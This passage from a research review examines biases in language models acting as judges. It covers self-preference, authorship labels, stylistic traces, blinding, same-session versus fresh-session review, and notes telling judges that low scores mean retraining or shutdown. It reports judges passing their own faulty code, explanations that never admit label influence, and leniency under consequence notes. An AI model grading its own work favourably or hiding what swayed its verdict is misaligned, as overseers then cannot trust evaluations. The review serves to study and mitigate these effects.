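| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 8.4% | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 9.8% | +7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 2.2% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 2.6% | +1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.7% | 7.5% | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.5% | 1.8% | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 10.3% | −6.8 |

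Half the judges were no more lenient towards their own family. GPT-5.2 passed no wrong steps from any model, so its results could not show a difference in leniency. The other figures are harder to interpret because they compare different candidates under one judge. Claude's wrong steps may simply have been harder to catch than other models'.

But that can't explain the difference between the two Gemini judges. They graded the same outputs and were about equally lenient towards other families, yet one was much harsher on Gemini's mistakes and the other much softer. A judge's family evidently doesn't determine how it treats that family's answers, so an evaluator would do better to test the particular model.

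*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that GPT-5, acting as a judge, was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. This ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts overall. It may also partly reflect the difficulty any judge would have in spotting a strong programmer's bugs. On instruction-following, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with no bias. A comparison on medical conversations is easier to interpret, with GPT-5 scoring its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

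### Familiar text

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it, because the text is the kind it would have written. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined this using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives each successive word or word fragment a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one quarter.

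They first measured bias by comparing the judges' choices with people's votes in Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.5%. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges. Some of the gap may reflect harder comparisons, since the few answers that beat GPT-4's may have won narrowly.

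Wataoka and colleagues grouped answers by perplexity. Most judges favoured the less surprising answer, and several did so more strongly than people did. When answers were equally predictable, most judges treated their own much like anyone else's. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship, but the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so the evidence comes from weaker open-weight models.

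Awuni and colleagues found the same link among models of the same family. Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds of support by about 1.35 before they adjusted for perplexity, and by about 1.12 afterwards. The log-odds coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

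This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Awuni and colleagues note that adding a variable can shift the coefficients in this kind of model, and that a judge may find a text predictable because it is good. They also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages, and the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, which left most of the variation in preference unexplained.

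### Shared beliefs or favouritism?

Familiarity also doesn't show whether a judge favours its family's answers or just shares their mistakes. If two models learned the same mistake, each other's statements of it will be predictable to them, and they will also tend to rate those statements as correct. Suppose Model P gives the schoolbook account of how a wing works, and a judge from P's family prefers that account while a judge from another family doesn't. Comparing the two judges' scores for P's answer would suggest a preference for P's family, even though P's relative would have chosen the same explanation from any author.

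Awuni and colleagues can't rule this out because their prompts had no answer key. Roytburg and colleagues come closer to ruling it out with their test on identical wrong answers, but they used only one judge at a time. Qwen2.5-72B may have argued for its wrong answer more persuasively than the substitutes did. If so, an unrelated judge would have preferred its version too.

An experiment that combined the two designs could separate belief from favouritism. It would use questions on which two model families, F and G, tend to make different mistakes. When asked how a wing produces lift, for example, models from F might claim that the air above the wing has to catch up with the air below, while models from G might claim that the wing stays up only because air strikes its underside. A model from each family would then write out both mistakes, keeping the argument the same, and people who don't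 know which model wrote each text would check that the content hadn't changed. This would produce four texts, with each mistake in each family's wording. Judges from F and G would compare every text with the same correct explanation, in both orders.

Suppose the F judge gives the catching-up mistake 45% support in either wording, and the G judge gives it 25% in either wording. Since the wording makes no difference, the F judge is favouring a belief, though a column comparison would show its 20 extra points of support for its family's usual answer as family preference. If the F judge instead gave the mistake 45% in F's wording and 25% in G's, while the G judge gave both versions 25%, the extra support would have to come from the way F writes. The G judge is needed for this comparison because both judges should prefer F's version if it were simply clearer.

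Researchers could then separate familiarity from recognition by changing how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed, as Awuni and colleagues suggest. If F's wording lost its advantage once both versions were equally predictable to the F judge, familiarity would be the likely cause. If the advantage remained, recognition would be a better candidate, and the researchers could test it by asking the judge which version its own family wrote.

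## Does hiding the author make a judge impartial?

A judge can infer who wrote an answer from a label or a trace. A *label* is an explicit statement of authorship, such as a model's name above the text or the words "your previous answer" in the prompt. A *trace* is a feature of the text that tends to go with a particular author, such as favourite words, a habit of bolding key terms, or a usual way of building an argument. Blinding removes labels but leaves traces, which nobody can remove without changing the answer. How much blinding achieves therefore depends on whether labels or traces influence judges.

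### What a name is worth

The largest label effects come from a small experiment with real model names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten blog titles. The models then chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of false names.

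Without names, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time. It chose them 60% of the time under its own name and 54.2% under ChatGPT's, but only 18.5% under Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's. Across the experiment, names shifted these votes by up to 50 percentage points. They shifted the ratings by at most 12 points, mostly on informativeness.

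The pattern looks much more like an effect of reputation than self-preference. Claude's name raised a post's score and Gemini's lowered it, whichever model was judging, and a model that scores its own writing lower when its name is attached isn't favoring itself. Ten titles and three judges are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Labels that say only whether a human or an AI wrote the text can also affect ratings. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o, and labelled the answers "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of who wrote them. All eight judges gave the same text higher trust ratings when it carried the human label, though for some judges the difference could have been due to chance. Forty people without medical training also trusted the human label more, with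 average ratings of 3.80 out of 5 under that label and 3.67 under the AI label. Yet both the judges and the people gave higher ratings to the answers GPT-4o had actually written, whatever the label.

Authorship labels may bias people more than models on some tasks. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) presented identical arguments under human, AI and mixed authorship labels, and found that the labels affected people's judgments of logical fallacies more than the models'.

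A judge's explanation of its verdict is poor evidence that a source label had no influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) attached invented sources to pairs of answers and then swapped them. On creative writing, the swap shifted between 7% and 45% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges' explanations mentioned the source in at most 2% of cases. An evaluator therefore has to swap the labels to find out whether they affect the verdicts.

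### "Your own selection"

A real model name such as "Claude" carries a reputation, and for one of the judges it is also the judge's own name. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by naming no model. They also found a way to remove prose style as a factor.

The study used 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or stylistic feature for a story. Ten models each selected 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether there is a story worth telling). No model wrote the sentences, so no judge was rating its own phrasing.

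In the blind round, several judges seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above other models' and GPT-5.5 did so by 0.86. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a model of the form

score = *β*₀ + *β* × own + judge + selector + selection

where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if it didn't. The last three terms absorb the judge's strictness, the general quality of the selecting model's choices, and whatever is peculiar to that one selection. What remains in *β* is the bonus for being the judge's own.

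With all ten judges, *β* was 0.18 points. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings for every criterion. A judge that gives nearly everything the same high score will look generous to its own selections if other judges rate those selections poorly. Without these two judges, *β* fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

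Dropping judges after seeing their scores invites suspicion, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the bonus differ from judge to judge. The average bonus was still 0.18, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The bonus varied between judges with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The safe conclusion is that there was no general self-preference, though some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

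To test the effect of labels, Chae and colleagues paired 40 of each judge's own selections with 40 by other models that the judge had scored almost identically when blind. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model". Scores were higher under the "own" label by 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for tellability, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality. The true source made almost no difference. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91 depending on the true source, and those labeled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48.

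Six of the ten judges gave higher scores than they had when blind to outputs they took to be their own, and lower scores to outputs they took to be another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for outputs they took to be their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for outputs it took to be another model's.

The effect also appeared in real prose, but it was smaller and less consistent. The same ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it did not simply make judges more generous across the board.

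This applies directly to systems in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts, because the draft is usually labelled in the prompt as the model's own, and removing that label has no downside.

### The same favourites without the names

Deleting a model's name from its answer doesn't make the answer anonymous, because ordinary answers reveal far more about their author than a list of borrowed sentences does. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek wrote an answer. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 88.9% of the time after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so word choice alone provides much of the signal.

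But that classifier was trained on 10,000 examples from each model, and its success doesn't show that a judge picks up the same traces or lets them affect its verdict. Ansari and colleagues examined judges' verdicts directly. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked a medical search service. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question with the model names hidden, scoring them on five criteria and ranking them from best to worst.

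Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

*D*(*j*, *q*) = [1/(*J* − 1)] × Σ *r*(*k*, *q*, *j*) − *r*(*j*, *q*, *j*)

Here *J* is the number of judges, *r*(*k*, *q*, *j*) is the rank that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*, and the sum covers every judge except *j*. The bias is the average rank the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank its author gives it. If the author ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is +2.

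Averaged over all judges and questions, the bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The average placings in the table follow from the win rates that Ansari and colleagues report. The last column comes from a separate test on 200 of the questions, in which every answer carried its author's name.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Change when names appeared |
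|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | −0.06 |

Showing the names lowered the average bias on those 200 questions by only 0.094 places, from +1.24 to +1.15. That is a drop of about 8%, when an increase was expected.

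Rankings are zero-sum, so a judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down. When every judge does this, the measured bias is larger than the lift each judge gives its own answer. Suppose eight judges agreed on everything except that each moved its own answer up by one place. Each answer would also lose a seventh of a place, on average, in the other judges' rankings, so the measured bias would be 8/7, or about 1.14. By the same arithmetic, a measured bias of 1.22 corresponds to a lift of about 1.07 places.

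Careless ranking can also make a judge appear to favor its own answers. A judge that ranked at random would put every answer at 4.5 on average, so one that ranks partly at random will place weak answers, including its own, higher than careful judges do. This could explain the small biases of the two Qwen judges, whose answers came last. It can't explain the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol, which put its own answers near the top while the other judges put them near the middle, at 4.7.

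Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower on the 5-point criteria than the other judges did. Terra may simply score all answers strictly. A ranking can help separate strictness from a bias against its own answers, because even a strict judge has to put the answers in order.

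Ansari and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient, where the bias was smaller but still present, between +0.53 and +0.62 places. Their blinded review by physicians was incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether Sol or the other seven judges assessed Sol's answers more accurately. The bias measures only how much a model disagrees with its peers about its own answers, and the model may sometimes be right.

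### Why the two results are compatible

Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference among blind judges and a clear effect from labels, while Ansari and colleagues found strong self-preference among blind judges and hardly any effect from labels. These findings may not conflict, because the two experiments gave judges different information.

When a model only selects sentences written by others, the result doesn't contain the model's own wording or layout. A simple classifier could still identify the selecting model 50.7% of the time, five times the rate for guessing, but the judges as a group didn't reward the pattern it detected. In that setting, a label was the only strong cue to authorship, and it changed scores. A medical answer, by contrast, contains its author's wording, layout and clinical habits. If those features are what appeal to the judge, they do so even when the author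 is unnamed, and adding the name has little further effect.

The labels also differed. "Your own selection" is unambiguous, but a judge may not recognize a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, especially if most of its training text predates the name.

Answer Rank Bias also can't detect the effect of reputation. Suppose the name "Claude Opus 5" lifted an answer by one place with every judge, including Claude. The rank Claude gave its own answer and the average rank from the other judges would both improve by one, so the difference between them would stay the same even though the model did better in the final table. The change of −0.094 therefore shows only that names had little effect on *self-preference*. Names could still have affected the ranking, and Saraf and colleagues' results suggest that they can affect it a lot, so the medical result doesn't justify leaving them on.

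These results don't prove that the medical judges responded to style. The two experiments also differ in subject, and in whether judges rated one item alone or ranked eight together. The Stanford team didn't alter the answers' style, so the judges may have favoured answers whose treatment advice matched their own, however it was worded. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to change the wording of the answers and keep the content.

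### Rewriting the answers

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied self-preference by having models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles, with a short reason for each choice. They focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, and counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. In these pairs, judges that identified an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

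Their first change was tiny. An outside model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made all the main judges more likely to pick the correct answer over their own. It also worked on four further judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts before | After two synonyms | Recognised its own answers before | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
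| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

(The first two columns cover only the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. The recognition figures cover all its answers.)

A gain of three to seven points from two words is striking, but three of these four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. The link with recognition is also weaker than the headline suggests, because Mistral Small gained the most but hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with.

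Two checks suggest that most of the effect came from authorship, not from the synonyms making the answer worse. Mahbub and Feng had 30 people compare 500 answers before and after the synonym edits, with five people on each, and found no detectable difference in quality. The same edits also changed judges' decisions much less when the judge had not written the answer.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the remaining differences in style by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers in a pair had the judge's own style. Self-preference increased, as did the rate at which judges recognised their own answers, which suggests that style was not the only cause of self-preference. Mahbub and Feng argue that when the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. But a judge may also write a poor paraphrase of an argument it considers wrong. Using an outside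 paraphraser for both answers would have been a cleaner test.

A further experiment crossed the two factors. Each judge chose between the other model's correct option, paired with a reason the judge had written, and its own wrong option, paired with a reason the other model had written. The three strongest judges became more likely to choose the correct option. Style and belief therefore both seem to affect the choice, and for strong judges familiar prose can sometimes outweigh their original opinion.

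This method has drawbacks as a general remedy. Only the judge's own answer was edited, so someone had to know which answer that was. Mahbub and Feng did not test what happens when both answers are edited, as they would have to be in ordinary blind grading. Counting the pairs each judge had originally gotten right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, including by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

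A more basic problem is that a rewrite can change the thing being graded. Mahbub and Feng also restyled computer programs, whose output a machine can check, and excluded the 2% of cases where the restyled version gave different output. In the remaining cases, judges generally got better at spotting that their own program was the faulty one. When the correct alternative was GPT-3.5's program, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%. But prose has no equivalent test to catch rewrites that change the meaning. In the draft that explains that a wing "turns air downwards", a model looking for a synonym might substitute "deflects", which is right but perhaps not on the publisher's word list, or "spins", which is wrong. One of the criteria is whether a twelve-year-old can follow the explanation, and that depends on the wording that the rewriter is supposed to neutralise.

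Paraphrasing doesn't hide the author well either. In the five-model experiment by Sun, Yin and colleagues, a classifier trained on paraphrased answers still identified the original author 91.4% of the time. Translating the answers into Chinese hid the author no better. Even with one-paragraph summaries, the classifier was right 58.1% of the time, and a summary leaves out much of what a judge should read.

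Rewriting the answers is more useful as a check than as a routine step. An evaluator can have an outside model restyle both answers in a sample of pairs, confirm that the meaning is intact, and count how many verdicts change. A person can then review the pairs whose verdict depends on the wording, and the official scores still come from the original answers.

### Stricter criteria

If a judge's taste in prose is the problem, criteria that don't depend on taste may help. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a given test. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of other model families. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5's code.

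On the coding tests, eight of twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On the instruction-following tests, eleven of twelve were above 1, but only two clearly so. Judges can therefore be biased even when the question is about commas, although for most of them the bias on the instruction-following tests was small or uncertain.

To check whether hard-to-spot bugs explained the high ratios, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs into bands by how often the twelve judges had assessed them correctly, then compared programs within each band. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three bands where it had failures to judge. But the ratio for GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest band, so difficulty explained much of its apparent bias there.

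They also asked nine open-weight judges whether each program was their own work. For a judge's own programs, the ratio was 1.88 when it answered yes and 0.72 when it answered no. A ratio of 0.72 means the judge was harsher on its own failures than on other models'. This could mean that judges favour text they recognise, even without a label. It could also mean that a judge tends to identify a program as its own because it rates the program correct, and the experiment doesn't rule that out.

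Asking the judge to reason for longer did not make it more impartial. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, its accuracy on the instruction-following tests rose from 84% of verdicts to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. It made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were in its own favour.

The open-ended medical conversations were graded on criteria that people wrote and no program can check. Judges showed more self-preference on criteria about communication or about when to send a patient to emergency care than on criteria about following instructions. The small Gemma 3 4B model overrated itself by nearly 11 points out of 100, while the two Llama judges, if anything, underrated themselves. These figures are less reliable than those for code because the only reference was the majority verdict of five judges, not an answer key.

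When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria and had judges rank answers to 100 of their medical questions on overall quality alone, the bias was +1.26 places, practically the same as with the five criteria. Those criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, were broad and left plenty of room for taste. A yes-or-no rubric still does better than a choice between two answers, which produced much more self-preference on the instruction-following tests.

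### What is left after blinding

Suppose the editor with the two drafts about the wing hides the names of Model P and Model Q from the judge. This removes the effect of reputation, any bonus for work labeled "your own", any penalty for work labeled "another model's", and the different treatment of work labeled as human or machine. It takes little effort and doesn't change the drafts.

Layout is the next easiest thing to equalise, because a program can strip out headings, bold type and bullet points without changing the words. In Sun, Yin and colleagues' experiment, a classifier identified the author 73.1% of the time from those elements alone, with every word blanked out. With only the plain words, a classifier was right 95.1% of the time. Stripping the layout is therefore worthwhile when layout isn't among the grading criteria, but it won't make the drafts anonymous.

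Blinding also doesn't remove preferences unrelated to authorship. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, about as large as the average judge's bias towards its own answers.

Hiding the author also doesn't change what the judge believes. If P is the judge and accepts the schoolbook account of lift, it will probably prefer the draft that gives that account, regardless of whether the author is named or whose style the draft is written in.

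## Does a fresh session make a judge more accurate?

A judge that grades an output in the same session where a model wrote it receives the author's name. The session may also contain the author's reasoning, earlier scores, other judges' votes and a statement of the verdict's consequences. Starting a new session is an easy way to remove all of this at once, but if the verdict then changes, an experimenter can't tell which piece of information swayed the judge. Researchers have therefore also tested some of these kinds of information separately, and the results are clearer than those from experiments that change the whole session.

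### What a shared session carries

The author's reasoning matters because a language model produces each word from everything that comes before it in the session. If Model P has just explained that the air above a wing must speed up to rejoin the air below, P will produce its verdict on the draft from text that includes this explanation, and a verdict against the draft would contradict it. A plausible argument can also lead a judge to accept a mistake it would have caught in the draft alone.

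An earlier score gives the judge a number to start from, which is how the revision notes in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment lowered ratings. Verdicts on other candidates can also influence the judge, and evaluators often run many items through one conversation to save money. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had twelve models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. Each model judged an item alone, then again after a history of 5 to 50 other items whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. The history changed the model's most common verdict in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history. Five earlier items had about as much effect as fifty, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items where the model's verdicts had varied when it judged them alone.

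The direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit describes an average pull of about five percentage points towards "no". By the paper's formula, however, the negative scores mean models said "no" less often after a mostly negative history. In a follow-up with two small models, both kinds of history raised the probability of "yes". A shift towards leniency would also fit *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026). In that study, a model found and repaired a fault in one solution, then received an identically worded request to check another.

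A judge that sees other judges' votes may move toward them or away from them. The closest evidence comes from *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), in which judges rated the same answer with and without statements about the question from six named people. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite, and Qwen 2.5's ratings hardly changed. An evaluator therefore can't correct for visible opinions by applying the same adjustment to every judge. Panel votes that influence one another also carry less information than votes cast separately.

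Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict gives it a reason unrelated to the candidate to prefer one verdict. For example, a judge trained to be agreeable may grade more leniently if it is told that a low score will lead to a model being retrained.

Telling a judge to ignore earlier context is a poor substitute for removing it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested models after conversations that had pressed false claims on them. An ordinary instruction to reset restored clean-session behaviour in only 2 of 14 model-dataset pairings. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, and replacing the history with a neutral summary restored it in 11. These models were answering rather than grading, but the warning Kapetanovic and colleagues gave their judges didn't help either.

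### Reviewing work in the session that produced it

The clearest evidence for a fresh session comes from code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. Tests showed which patches worked. The ratings were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new session, 0.92 when the rating was a follow-up question in the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Sharing a session mainly raised the ratings of patches that didn't work.

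Merely stating that the model had written the patch had little effect, unlike the "your own selection" label in Chae and colleagues' experiment. The bias was also weaker when the researchers inserted someone else's work into the conversation as the judge's own. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples could therefore miss most of the problem. The gap may differ in size on harder work, because a score of 0.99 suggests that the bad patches were fairly easy to spot in a fresh session.

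Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a broader kind of review and found much less. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then had errors planted in them, five in each, for a total of 150. The same model reviewed every artifact under four conditions, three times each:

- in the session that had produced it;
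- in that session again, with the first review visible;
- as a "subagent" in a new session, with the original request and the artifact;
- in a new session with only the artifact.

A program matched the reported faults to the planted errors. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that matched, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the review found. *F1* is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so applying the formula to the other columns won't give exactly the F1 figures below.

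| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded |
| Subagent with the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

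The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also did better than the subagent (p = 0.057) and a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), but those differences were not statistically significant.

These results revise the first version of the paper, which claimed significant leads over all three alternatives and the same ranking in every run. Song had tested only the first run, the only one in which the fresh session came first. While reusing the records, Song found that 92% of the fault descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that they were genuine reviews, so Song excluded that run. Including it would have made all three leads significant, which shows how little data supported the original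 claim.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The fresh reviewer lacked the original request as well as the conversation, so its result reflects both changes. It also usually wrote in English, while the same-session reviewer wrote in Korean, and the matching program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. The scoring counted real faults that nobody had planted as false alarms. Perhaps most importantly, the errors were added to the artifacts in separate sessions after the author had finished, so the original conversation contained no defence of them. To test whether an author's arguments keep a reviewer from noticing mistakes, the author must have made and defended those mistakes. The models in Khullar and colleagues' study at least reviewed their own mistakes, which may be one reason the effect was larger there.

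Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, also compared which faults the reviews reported. A fresh-session review and a same-session review shared 59.9% of their findings on average, while two fresh-session reviews shared 52.2%. So a fresh session didn't seem to make the model find different faults.

### Why more rounds added noise

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review helps when one fresh review misses most of the errors. It used the same 30 artifacts, though it starts from the first study's uncorrected results. In one version, the reviewer wrote questions for the author, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer received the artifact with the questions and answers. In another version, the new reviewer got only the questions, and in a third, only the artifact.

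| Rounds | Real errors found | False alarms | Repeats | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Two, with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Two, with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Two, both with the artifact only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

(Counts are averages per artifact, out of five planted errors. The single-round F1 is higher than in the first study because Song used a more forgiving matching program.)

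Every version of the second round found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. The version with questions and answers added 0.37 real errors and 3.24 false alarms per artifact, about nine false alarms for each new error. Song's explanation is that the first round catches the easy errors, so a reviewer under pressure to find something new reports doubtful ones. The conversation also distracted reviewers in a pilot, who began criticising the author's answers instead of the artifact. An instruction not to do this reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5.

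Pressure to find something new can't explain the worst result, in the last row, because the second reviewer there didn't know that a first round had taken place. Together, the two reviews produced 18.4 findings, about twice the 9.3 of a single review. The simpler explanation is that a second list adds its own false alarms, while most of its correct findings repeat the first list. Song also counted those repeats against precision. Without them, the averages in the table give an F1 of roughly 41% for one round and 35% for two separate ones, so a single round still scores higher, but its lead is about half as large.

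This result is about combining lists of faults. It isn't evidence against asking for a verdict twice, as the editor does when showing the two drafts about the wing in both orders, because a second verdict doesn't add faults to a list.

### A sentence about the consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta and colleagues kept the candidate responses the same and changed only what the judge read about the consequences of its verdict. They assembled 1,520 responses to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test safety, and MT-Bench, which asks general questions. The responses included good answers, subtly flawed or harmful ones, refusals, and openly harmful ones. Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, labelled every response safe or unsafe under four conditions. One condition mentioned no consequences. Each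 of the others added a short note with one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

Averaged over the two safety collections, the notes reduced "unsafe" verdicts by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note. When the note mentioned deployment, DeepSeek-R1's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful HarmBench responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, the largest drop on those collections.

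Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons, covering three judges, three notes, four kinds of response and two collections. They report a lenient shift or no shift in 58 of them, but their detailed tables show 56, with 46 lenient shifts and 10 unchanged. The other 16 shifted towards strictness. The tilt towards leniency is still clear, but it comes mostly from HarmBench, where 30 comparisons shifted towards leniency and 3 towards strictness. On WildGuard, the split was 16 to 13. All three notes share a baseline, so the 72 comparisons aren't independent, and one unusually strict set of baseline verdicts would make all three look lenient.

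The consequences themselves may not have caused the shift. The notes also told the judge that it was part of a safety audit or some other official evaluation, and no condition used an equally official note that left out the consequences. The deployment note had almost the same average effect as the retraining note, although the researchers had expected the deployment note to make judges stricter because an unsafe model would reach millions of people. This suggests that judges may have been reacting to the official setting.

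Leniency can also be correct. On safe HarmBench answers, all three notes cut Qwen's false alarms from 10.0% to 7.3%. Leniency did harm in the borderline cases, where the judge let more bad responses through.

A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments. A count of zero is a little suspicious, because the keywords included "production" and "consequence", which should occasionally appear in any discussion of harmful requests. Still, the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study rarely mentioned source labels either.

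### What the judge still needs

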